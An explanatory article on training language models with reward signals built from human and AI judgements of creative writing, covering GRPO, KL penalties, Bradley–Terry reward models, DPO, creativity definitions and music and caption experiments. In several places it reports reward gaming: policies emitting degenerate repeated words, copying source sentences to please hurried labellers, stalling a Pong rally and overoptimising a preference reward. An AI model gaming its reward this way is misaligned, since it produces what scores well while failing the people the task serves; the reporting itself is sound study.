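# Training AI models on human and AI judgements of creativity

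## Training a model when no answer can be checked

Developers train AI language models on judgements of creativity to improve the stories, poems and other inventive writing the models produce. Judges, who may be ordinary readers, professional writers or other AI models, pick the pieces they think are better, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the judges favoured. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by making attempts and receiving scores for them. Reinforcement learning is simplest when a program can do the scoring, as with a sum or a piece of software. No program can check a poem in this way, so developers have to base the score on people's opinions, a model's opinions, or writing that people already admire.

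### From prediction to reward

A language model takes some text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write a poem, the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole poem, given the prompt. In this sense, the model is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

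The term "reward" comes from reinforcement learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) explains how the parts of reinforcement learning correspond to text generation. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the result is the text with that token added. Only the reward has no obvious counterpart. In chess the rules define the reward, but for most writing developers have to build one from data.

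In *pretraining*, developers adjust the model's parameters over an enormous body of text to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it won't necessarily do what a user asks. Given a request for a poem about frost, it may well continue with a list of further poetry assignments. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers use the same procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, each a prompt with a good response, and the model learns to imitate them. But this only raises the probability of the examples, and doesn't use any information about which of the model's own poems are better than the others.

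In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes several outputs for a prompt. Each output gets a score, called the *reward*, which training tries to raise. An update then makes the high-scoring outputs more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.

### Four poems and their scores

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used way of making the update. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of outputs for the same prompt.

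Suppose the policy writes four poems about frost and they score 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5. Subtracting it gives each poem an *advantage*: −0.3, 0, 0 and +0.3. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.21, and dividing by it turns the advantages into about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The update then raises the probability of every token in the best poem and lowers the probability of every token in the worst. The two in the middle exert no push either way. All the tokens of a poem share its advantage, so a limp third line in the best poem gets as much credit as a brilliant last one. (With four poems the estimate is rough; the DeepSeek team sampled 64 outputs per question.)

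A poem's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the others in its group, so the best of four dreadful poems still gets a positive advantage. Because of the division, if the four poems had scored 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, their advantages would again have been −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out this bias for exam-like questions, where it gives extra weight to those that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. With poems, the worry is that a gap of 0.02 may be only noise in the judging, yet it pushes the policy as hard as a gap of 0.6.

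A model trained only to maximise a reward can drift into nonsense. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained a model to continue passages of fiction, with the reward coming from a classifier trained to recognise positive Amazon reviews. When nothing but this reward constrained the training, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

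The usual remedy is the *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) The penalty is zero for a poem that the starting model would have written just as readily, and large for a string that it would almost never have written, so training favours such a string only if its reward is larger still. The developers choose the penalty's weight. At a weight of 0.1, a poem that training has made twenty times more likely has about 0.3 subtracted from its reward. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep some variety in the outputs and to keep the policy near the kind of text for which the reward was valid. The penalty also helped define the task, because they asked people to judge style alone and relied on the penalty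 to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

Some developers leave out the penalty on how far the policy moves. *AgentMath* (2025) does so when training on mathematics, so that the policy explores more freely. This is easier to defend for mathematics than for poetry, because a correct answer stays correct however far the policy moves, but a reward learned from opinions about one kind of poem may be useless once the policy writes another kind.

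### Checkable and judged rewards

In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward for a mathematical question is 1 if the output is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise. If a model attempts 17 × 24 four times and gets 408 once, the mean reward is 0.25. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct attempt an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. For software, the reward can depend on whether the program passes its tests. *StoryAlign* (2026), which deals with rewards for story generation, attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming to checkable rewards like these, and contrasts those fields with writing, which has no standard solution to compare against.

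Creativity is often called non-quantifiable. Here, that means people can give a poem a score, such as 7 out of 10, but no procedure independent of judges determines which score is right. Parts of a writing task may still be checkable. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the first letter of each sentence, but not whether the poem is good.

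Averaging the ratings of a panel of twenty readers gives a definite number, but a second panel of twenty may give a different average without anyone having made a mistake, and nothing outside the two panels can settle which was right. By contrast, a panel that voted that 17 × 24 is 398 would be wrong, because multiplying the numbers gives 408.

Developers have three substitutes for the missing check:

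- **Admired examples.** *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from work that people already hold to be good and infers a reward under which that work comes out near the top.
- **Human comparisons.** People look at two or more outputs for the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a separate *reward model* to predict those choices, and it then scores far more outputs than people could read.
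- **A model's judgements.** In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), a language model supplies some or all of the verdicts, often with the help of a *rubric*, a written list of criteria.

A reward learned from judgements is only as good as the judges. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which tries to learn a reward that recognises expert writing, notes that non-experts' preferences cannot establish that writing is of expert quality. Models are cheaper judges than people, but they do not always prefer the same things. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people and models had substantially different preferences when judging long answers with citations, and that surface features such as length swayed some model judges.

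### How the methods developed

The oldest of the three ideas came from work on decision problems in general. The usual problem is to find the best behaviour for a given reward. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) started with behaviour that was already optimal and tried to find the reward it optimises. They had two uses in mind, learning a skill from an expert and working out what a natural system is pursuing. However, many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because all behaviours then do equally well. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that separated the observed behaviour as much as possible from inferior alternatives.

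*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses tasks that people can recognise when done well but cannot necessarily demonstrate for a model to learn from, such as moving a robot whose body is nothing like a human one. In its best-known case, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips without anyone writing a formula for a backflip. The researchers watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better clip of each pair. The robot learned from around 900 such choices, which took less than an hour to make. The researchers used choices rather than scores because they had found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them. They turned the choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one clip depends only on the difference between the two clips'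 scores.

The same experiments revealed a problem that the method still has. The team simulated judgements from a game's true score. When it collected them only at the start of training, a policy playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of what mattered, because its training comparisons came from early play that soon stopped resembling the policy's own. Researchers therefore have to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes.

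Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language two years later, and one of their tasks comes close to the subject of creativity. A version of GPT-2 continued short passages from books by 24 tokens, roughly a sentence. Paid labellers saw four continuations and chose the most "vividly descriptive" one or, in a second version of the task, the most positive and happy. After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's in 86% of cases for description and 88% for happiness. They also preferred the happy continuations to those of a model trained on the Amazon-review program in 77% of cases, so the human choices contained information that the ready-made measure lacked.

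A single vivid sentence is far from a good story. Even on the happiness task, two labellers agreed on the best of four continuations only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, while the researchers agreed with one another 62% of the time. Training went worse on summarising news articles and Reddit posts. The policy learned to copy whole sentences from its source, yet labellers preferred its summaries to ones people had written. The researchers suspected that hurried labellers were checking mainly for copying, because that is quick to check. The policy had learned to produce the summaries labellers chose, but these were not what the researchers had meant by good summaries.

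Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, combined three training steps to make InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. First, 40 contractors wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the researchers used PPO to train the model to score higher on the reward model, using about 31,000 further prompts that needed no human labels. Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

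The training material included creative requests from the start. Nearly 46% of the prompts in the comparison data asked for a piece of text, and one of the paper's examples is a short story about a bear who makes friends with a seal at the beach. Ouyang and colleagues said the model had learned the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and did not claim that these represented human values in general.

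### Where the judgements come from in 2026

Later methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, still need somebody to make the comparisons. Companies now buy many of these comparisons from specialist vendors. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth around $500,000, under which the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks and the buyer expects to discard much of the early data. Buyers want judgements on outputs from the model they are training or a closely related one, much as the Pong result would suggest. Chatbots also collect preferences during ordinary use, by showing users two responses or a thumbs-up button.

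Public comparison data tends to combine several sources. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, uses about 109,000 comparisons. One source consists of choices by professional annotators who also wrote down their reasons, and another consists of pairs of programs, one of which has had bugs deliberately added. The data covers general conversation, mathematics and code, but has no category for creative writing. There are collections for fiction, including one mentioned in *StoryAlign* with 43,827 human-labelled pairs.

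For writing, the vendors have moved towards professionals. The screenwriter Robin Palmer told CBS News, in *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, that she spends 30 hours a week teaching chatbots creative writing through the recruitment company Mercor. Poets can earn up to $150 an hour there, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Some of this work involves more than choosing between two texts. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), describes a former content marketer's work on a project where people wrote an ideal answer to a question and then a detailed list of what made it ideal. The feature reports that AI companies have paid billions of dollars for such criteria because no objective test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy.

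It is harder to find out how carefully people do the judging. One contractor told Bianet, in *Humans in the machine*, that the client on her project had sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. That is one person's account, but Ziegler's team also suspected that hurried labellers were behind their copied summaries. A buyer also can't be sure that a person did the judging. Mercor requires contractors to use time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI, and a spokeswoman told Mint that some had been caught doing this. Developers also use AI judgements deliberately, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

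## What a judge is asked: helpfulness, fairness and creativity compared

Developers first have to tell judges, whether people or models, what to look for. A judge can answer both "Which answer is more helpful?" and "Which poem is more creative?" by picking A or B, but the questions differ in who is in a position to know the answer, whether a judge can tell from one output or needs several, and whether a disagreement between two judges means that one of them is mistaken. Fairness, which researchers have also tried to train from people's judgements, differs from both on these points.

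### Helpfulness

An answer is helpful to the extent that it meets the need of the person who asked. If someone asks why their bread isn't rising and the answer is old yeast, they can buy new yeast and see whether the bread rises. They are the best judge of whether the answer helped, and they don't need to know what answers other people got.

Helpfulness is sometimes hard to judge. Someone who asks about a rash may be delighted with a confident answer that only a doctor would recognise as wrong. Paid labellers often judge answers to other people's requests, so they have to guess what those people needed. Two labellers may disagree about advice on baking bread because one imagines a beginner and the other a professional baker, or because one of them knows little about yeast. Some check would usually settle the disagreement, such as asking the person who made the request or baking another loaf.

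### Fairness

Fairness concerns how one person's treatment compares with another's. A reference letter written by a chatbot can look fair by itself. To find out whether the chatbot writes warmer letters for men than for equally good women, a judge needs letters for both. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, retell a remark by the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whom police hit during the Columbia University protests of the 1960s. He reportedly said that they had treated him unjustly, because he hadn't provoked them, but not unfairly, because they were doing the same to everyone else.

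Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a formal version in 2012, called *individual fairness*, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. It doesn't specify who counts as similar. Jung and colleagues thought that people often can't define fairness but can recognise it in particular cases, so they designed a way to ask participants about pairs of people. For each pair, A and B, a participant can require the system to treat them alike, to treat A at least as well as B, or to treat B at least as well as A, or can leave the pair unconstrained. A program then searches for the most accurate predictor that respects these answers, within a chosen tolerance. Suppose a participant wants two loan applicants treated alike and the tolerance is 0.1. A predictor that approves one with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.5 exceeds the tolerance by 0.2.

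The researchers tried this with 43 undergraduates, using records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants and was asked only whether the two should get the same prediction. The students saw each defendant's sex, age, race, criminal history and the severity of the charge, but not whether the defendant had reoffended. The researchers then trained a separate predictor for each student on all 5,829 records, and varied the tolerance from 0, where the predicted probabilities had to match exactly, to 1, where the student's answers had no effect.

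The best predictor was wrong about 32% of the time without fairness constraints and 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss, with the most demanding ones. For some students, a slight rise in error greatly reduced unfairness. For others, the trade-off was about as bad as replacing some of the predictions with random guesses. Accuracy tended to fall more for students who marked more pairs, but even among those who marked about 16 pairs, the error varied by nearly 8 percentage points at a tolerance of 0.3. When the researchers pooled all 1,432 judgements, roughly a quarter of them accounted for all the difficulty.

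The experiment showed that a program can enforce judgements of this kind, and that people's judgements differ a great deal. It is weaker evidence about what is fair. The students were not defendants, and Jung and colleagues, who think affected people and experts should do the judging, warned against drawing policy conclusions. They also reported results only on the training data. Their method doesn't require participants to agree, and the study had no correct answers to compare their judgements with. A student may have misread a record, but two students who read it correctly could still disagree about whether a young man's juvenile offences should count against him.

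Other researchers tried different questions in the same year. *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (2019) asked people about pairs of hypothetical defendants, including which of the two would benefit more from the program's decision, and tested two ways of combining individual views into one definition. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) argued that a human judge could hardly compare defendants of different races fairly, so it ranked defendants within each group by COMPAS score and matched people across groups by rank. This avoids asking judges to compare defendants across races, but it requires deciding in advance what counts as fair between groups.

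More recently, Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, separated two judgements: which people are similar, and how far apart their scores may be. One of Shah's examples shows that combining standards that disagree about who is similar can require larger changes to scores. Four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One standard requires the first two people's scores to be within 1/6 of each other, and likewise the last two. Another requires this only of the middle two. A program can satisfy either standard without moving any score by more than 1/12. To satisfy both, it has to bring the first and last scores within 1/2 of each other, which means moving each by 1/4, three times as far. Shah also points out that the result depends on which pairs people choose to protect. If the rules only cover pairs within the same community, a program could give everyone in one community 0 and everyone in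 another 1 without breaking any rule.

### Definitions of creativity

Psychologists often define a creative idea as one that is both original and effective, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger called the "standard definition" in 2012. An effective poem might move the reader, be funny or fulfil the request. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden instead defines a creative idea as new, surprising and valuable.

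Boden distinguishes between ideas that are new to the person who has them (psychological creativity, or *P-creativity*) and ideas that nobody has had before, as far as anyone knows (historical creativity, or *H-creativity*). She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's idea is P-creative but not H-creative, because Shakespeare had it first.

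An idea is new only relative to a *reference set*, the collection of things it is compared with. For P-creativity the set is whatever the maker has already thought of, and for H-creativity it is everything people have ever made, which is more than any judge has seen. Researchers who compute novelty therefore have to choose a smaller set. *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training on creativity ratings, used other answers to the same prompt. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a score based on overlap with web text depended on which collection of web text was used.

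Surprise depends on the judge as well. It may come from an unlikely combination, from an unexpected idea that fits a familiar style, or from an idea that had seemed impossible within that style. Boden finds the last the most interesting, but only someone who knows the style can be surprised by it. Value varies too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Creativity* entry notes that what people consider novel and effective depends on the time, the culture and the evaluator's background.

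### Simonton's formula

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, turned a three-part definition into arithmetic. The Patent Office requires an invention to be new, useful and nonobvious. Simonton gave each quality a number from 0 to 1 and multiplied them: creativity = novelty × utility × surprise. He later wrote the formula in terms of what goes on in the maker's head. In the version given by Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, it is

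c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here p is the idea's initial probability (1 if it comes to mind immediately), u is its final usefulness, and v is how much the maker knew about that usefulness beforehand. So 1 − p measures originality and 1 − v measures surprise.

Suppose a poet wants an image of frost. "A blanket of white" comes to mind at once and works fairly well, as the poet knew it would. Calling frost a receipt for the heat that the night has taken is less likely to come to mind, and the poet has only a hunch that it will work. A random string of letters is even less likely to come to mind, but it is useless. The table gives plausible values for all three. The values for the receipt come from Simonton's worked example, and the others are invented.

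| Idea | Originality (1 − p) | Usefulness (u) | Surprise (1 − v) | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A blanket of white" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.23 |
| Frost as a receipt | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.77 |
| Random string | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

The last column shows why Simonton multiplies the three qualities. If he averaged them, gibberish would score almost as high as the good image and far higher than the cliché. His own examples are an aeroplane made of cinder blocks, which is highly original, and a reinvented wheel, which is highly useful. Neither is creative, but adding their qualities would give both a high score. A rubric that adds separate marks for originality and quality could have the same problem.

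Multiplying also makes high scores rare. *What is a creative idea?* (2015) describes a simulation of 10,000 ideas with random values for the three quantities, in which creative ideas were rare when the values were multiplied and common when they were added. If the three values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, about 3% of their products exceed 0.5, compared with half of their averages.

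The formula works better as a definition than as a way to measure creativity. Nobody can observe p or v in a poet's head, and multiplication isn't the only rule that gives gibberish a zero. Taking the lowest of the three numbers would do so too, and would give the receipt 0.5. The definition of v has also changed. In 2012 it was the maker's expectation that the idea would work, so a useless string that nobody expected to work got the maximum score for surprise. In 2022 it became the maker's knowledge of how useful the idea was. Someone who types random letters knows they are useless, so the surprise score falls to 0. The product is zero under both definitions because the usefulness is zero.

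On Simonton's account, two judges can also disagree about creativity without either being wrong. In California in the 1870s, Pelton and Hesse independently designed the same water wheel for gold mining. Pelton got the key idea from a chance event involving splashing water, and he patented the design. Hesse thought it was a fairly obvious extension of an earlier one and didn't bother to apply for a patent. The wheels were equally useful, but Pelton was more surprised by his. Readers also differ in what they already know, so an image that astonishes one may be familiar to another from a poem she read at school.

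A group's average score can therefore hide disagreement among its members. *Little-c creativity, Big-C Creativity* (2015) defines a field's verdict as the average of its members' scores and uses the variance to measure how much they agree. If ten readers all give a poem 0.4, the average is 0.4 and the variance is 0. If four give it 1 and six give it 0, the average is the same, but the variance is 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25 for scores between 0 and 1. A developer who keeps only the average can't tell a poem that everyone finds middling from one that some people love. Simonton expects physicists to predict their colleagues' verdicts fairly well, psychologists less well and poets worst of all. Later experiments have measured how much judges of creative work agree.

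### Four hard cases

The random string has probably never been produced before, but it has no value, so it fails every definition above. Boden similarly argues that combining ideas at random, which she compares to shaking marbles in a bag, produces something worth keeping only if someone can find an intelligible link between the ideas.

A flawless pastiche is harder to judge, such as a new poem about frost that experts can't distinguish from Emily Dickinson's work. The poem is effective and nobody has written those exact words before, but the style is already familiar from Dickinson. Boden would give it some credit, because she counts finding new things within an existing style as *exploratory* creativity, but she would reserve the deepest kind for changing the style itself. A judge who has never read Dickinson may well credit the poem with inventing the style. If that judge disagrees with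 a Dickinson scholar, the disagreement does involve something close to an error, because it comes from not knowing Dickinson's work.

A joke no longer surprises a listener who has heard it before, and may give them much less pleasure. That doesn't make its inventor less creative, since their creativity depended on what they knew when they made it up, but it does affect ratings. A labeller reading their two-hundredth frost poem of the week compares it with the 199 they have already read, whereas an ordinary user may be reading their first.

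The last case is a model that gives every user the same fine image. Suppose a hundred people ask for a poem about frost and all of them get the receipt. Each person sees one poem and finds the image fresh. In Simonton's terms, each reader might put the originality at 0.9, because they probably wouldn't have thought of the image themselves. But if the model uses it in 90% of its frost poems, the model's p is 0.9 and the originality is 0.1. With the other two values unchanged, the product falls from 0.405 to 0.045.

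A reader who sees only one poem could not have discovered this repetition, however expert or careful, because the evidence is in the other ninety-nine. A second model that wrote a hundred equally good poems with a hundred different images would get the same ratings, one poem at a time, and so the same average reward. If judges rated the receipt even slightly higher than the other images, training would favour the repetitive model. Suppose they give poems with the receipt 0.80 and poems with any other image 0.79. A model that uses the receipt with probability q then has an average reward of 0.79 + 0.01q, which is highest when q is 1 and the model always uses the receipt. A KL penalty with a large enough weight can prevent this, but it can only preserve variety that the starting model already had.

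Showing the judge two poems for the same prompt, as developers do in RLHF, doesn't help much. If both poems contain the receipt, the judge may notice, but still has to choose one, and the comparison records only that choice. The judge would need to see perhaps twenty of the model's frost poems together. But a verdict of "too repetitive" would apply to the whole set, and a method such as GRPO needs a score for each poem, so developers would still have to decide which of the twenty should get lower scores.

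## Learning a reward from pairwise choices

A judge who compares two stories reports only which one they preferred. In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to many such choices, and this model then scores everything the policy writes.

### Turning choices into scores

The two stories usually come from a model that has had supervised fine-tuning. Some developers also ask the judge how strong the preference is, for instance on an eight-point scale. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that they still tend to reduce the answer to A or B before training the reward model.

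The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects these choices to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two stories, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the first story scores 1.2 and the second 0.5, the difference is 0.7, and the model predicts that people prefer the first story 67% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

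Training lowers a *loss*, a number that is large when the reward model gave a low probability to the choice the judge actually made:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.40 if the judge picks the first story and 1.10 if the judge picks the second. Training then raises the chosen story's score and lowers the other's, each by an amount proportional to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome. With a step size of 0.5, if the judge picks the second story, each score moves by 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.33. The first story drops from 1.2 to 0.87, the second rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and the predicted chance that the judge picks the first story falls from 67% to 51%. If the judge had picked the first story, each score would have moved by 0.17, and that chance would have risen to 74%.

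In practice the scores come from a neural network, often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark for judging creative writing, includes a reward model of this kind trained on pairs of stories. Each training step changes the network's parameters, which changes the scores of similar stories as well as those of the pair it trained on, so the model can score a story that nobody has judged.

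If a hundred people compare the same two stories and 67 prefer the first, the scores settle at a gap of about 0.7, because at that point 67 small upward adjustments to the gap cancel 33 large downward ones. The gap therefore depends on how often people prefer a story, not how strongly. A story that 60% of readers love and the rest find slightly worse than its rival leads by 0.41, while one that 99% of readers find very slightly better leads by 4.6.

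### From scores to a new policy

Developers then train the policy to raise

expected reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where the second part is the KL penalty and β is its weight. Call the starting model's probability for a story π₀(y). The policy that makes this quantity as large as possible gives each story the probability

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all possible stories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

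The proof starts by rearranging the formula to get r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective for any policy π gives β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy does better than π*.

Suppose the starting model can write only two stories for a prompt. It writes one that scores 1.2 with probability 20% and one that scores 0.5 with probability 80%. The best policy writes the higher-scoring story 33% of the time at β = 1, 50% at β = 0.5, and 99.6% at β = 0.1. In all three cases, the same third of the judges prefer the lower-scoring story. If the starting model gives a story zero probability, the best policy does too, whatever the story's reward.

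Nobody can calculate Z for a real model, because that would mean summing over every possible story. Methods such as PPO and GRPO instead move the policy towards the optimum by sampling stories and adjusting their probabilities.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid both the separate reward model and the sampling. They started with the rearranged formula:

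r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both stories answer the same prompt, so Z is the same for both and cancels out. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy being trained, π, in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

A language model can compute every probability in this formula, so developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons. In effect, the policy's change from the starting model serves as the reward.

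With β = 0.1, to predict that 67% of people prefer the first story, the policy must raise that story's probability about 1,100-fold relative to the second's. The change per token is small, because a story's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If both stories are 500 tokens long, it is enough to raise the probability of each token in the first by about 0.7% and lower that of each token in the second by the same amount. Because the loss depends only on the relative change, it can also fall while both stories become less likely, as long as the rejected story's probability falls by a larger factor.

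Like reward-model training, DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a conversation. They did not test whether it made writing more creative. DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, which may stop resembling what the policy now produces, as happened with the early Pong comparisons. It still uses the Bradley–Terry model, so it has the same problems when judges don't behave as that model assumes.

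### Early trials on music and cartoon captions

In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) applied RLHF to MusicLM, a Google model that generates music from a written description. Members of the public typed a prompt into a web page, heard two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to the one they preferred. The researchers deliberately didn't tell them what to listen for. After discarding choices by people who hadn't played both clips, the researchers had 300,000 comparisons.

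Their Bradley–Terry reward model predicted 60% of the choices in a held-out set, where guessing would get 50%. When members of the team judged 156 of the pairs themselves, they also agreed with the users 60% of the time. An earlier OpenAI project had estimated 73–77% agreement for summaries. The reward model may still have had more to learn, even though it matched the users' choices as often as the team did. If every listener sided with the common taste 72% of the time, independently of the others, two listeners would agree 60% of the time, but a model that always predicted the common taste would be right 72% of the time.

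The users chose the clip that scored higher on an automatic measure of prompt match only 51.6% of the time, and the clip with better predicted sound quality 53.3% of the time, so they were responding mainly to other qualities. The reward models' accuracy fell from 60% to 56% when they were given only three to five seconds of each clip, which suggests that how the music develops matters too.

Even this weak signal improved the music. Experienced listeners compared clips for 101 prompts, with three listeners per comparison, and preferred the model trained on user choices to the original in 74% of the cases that weren't ties. A model trained only on the two automatic measures did better against the original, at 83%, but the two trained models came out about equal when listeners compared them directly. Training on the automatic measures first and user choices afterwards gave the best result,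 87%. Training on the preference reward for more than about 2,000 steps began to overoptimise it, whereas the automatic rewards took around 10,000 steps to optimise. Users supplied the training choices, but hired listeners judged the results, so the study didn't measure whether the users were happier. The review *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025) credits MusicRL with pioneering large-scale preference learning for music.

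Cartoon captions offered far more data. Every week *The New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. Zhang, Jain and colleagues (*Humor in AI*, 2024) assembled more than 250 million ratings of 2.2 million captions from eight years of contests. They trained models to write captions using supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO, among other methods. Preference training gave only limited gains, and even GPT-4 and Claude wrote worse captions than the best human contestants. Versions of GPT-4 judged the trained models' captions, on 91 cartoons, and their judgements are weaker evidence of what people find funny than human ratings would be.

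Later work has made more progress on recognising funny captions. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) reports that a small amount of human data brought a model to expert level at ranking them. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026) trains models to find what is incongruous in a cartoon and how a caption makes sense of it. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) uses the ratings for a harder test, in which a model has to spot a top-ten caption among ten others ranked around 1,000th in the same contest. But a model that can choose the funniest of several captions may be unable to write one as good.

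### Do judgements of creative work fit the model?

The Bradley–Terry model makes strong assumptions about judges, including that one number determines preferences and that it makes no difference who is judging. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these among several assumptions that often fail in practice.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) tests whether one scale can fit all judges of AI and human stories. The researchers trained a separate program for each reader to predict their preferences from features of the text, then grouped the readers by which features mattered most. General readers fell mostly into one of two groups, while literature students were spread across both. The researchers concluded that preferences varied with expertise, although they had not given the programs this information. The readers came from different datasets, so some of the difference may come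 from the stories they were given. Still, a single score for each story can't represent two groups that value different things.

Pooling readers' choices can produce scores that contradict the majority. Suppose 100 readers judge three stories. Sixty of them rank the stories A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and everyone prefers B to C. If developers collect equal numbers of all three comparisons and fit the Bradley–Terry model, the scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of readers prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A.

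*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that preference learning combines differing judges' preferences in this way whenever the data doesn't record the differences. The result matches a voting rule called the *Borda count*, which gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. Here B gets 140 points, A gets 120 and C gets 40. The developers never decided to use that rule, though B may well be the better story to publish, since nobody ranks it last. They also can't easily recover the two groups from pairwise choices. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), that requires judges to rank at least three outputs.

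A reward model's preference between two options can depend on which other options were compared with them. If the developers had never collected comparisons with C, the reward model would have favoured A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation of the same problem. With two options, the RLHF policy almost always chose the majority's favourite, but when a third was added, it switched almost entirely to the other original option.

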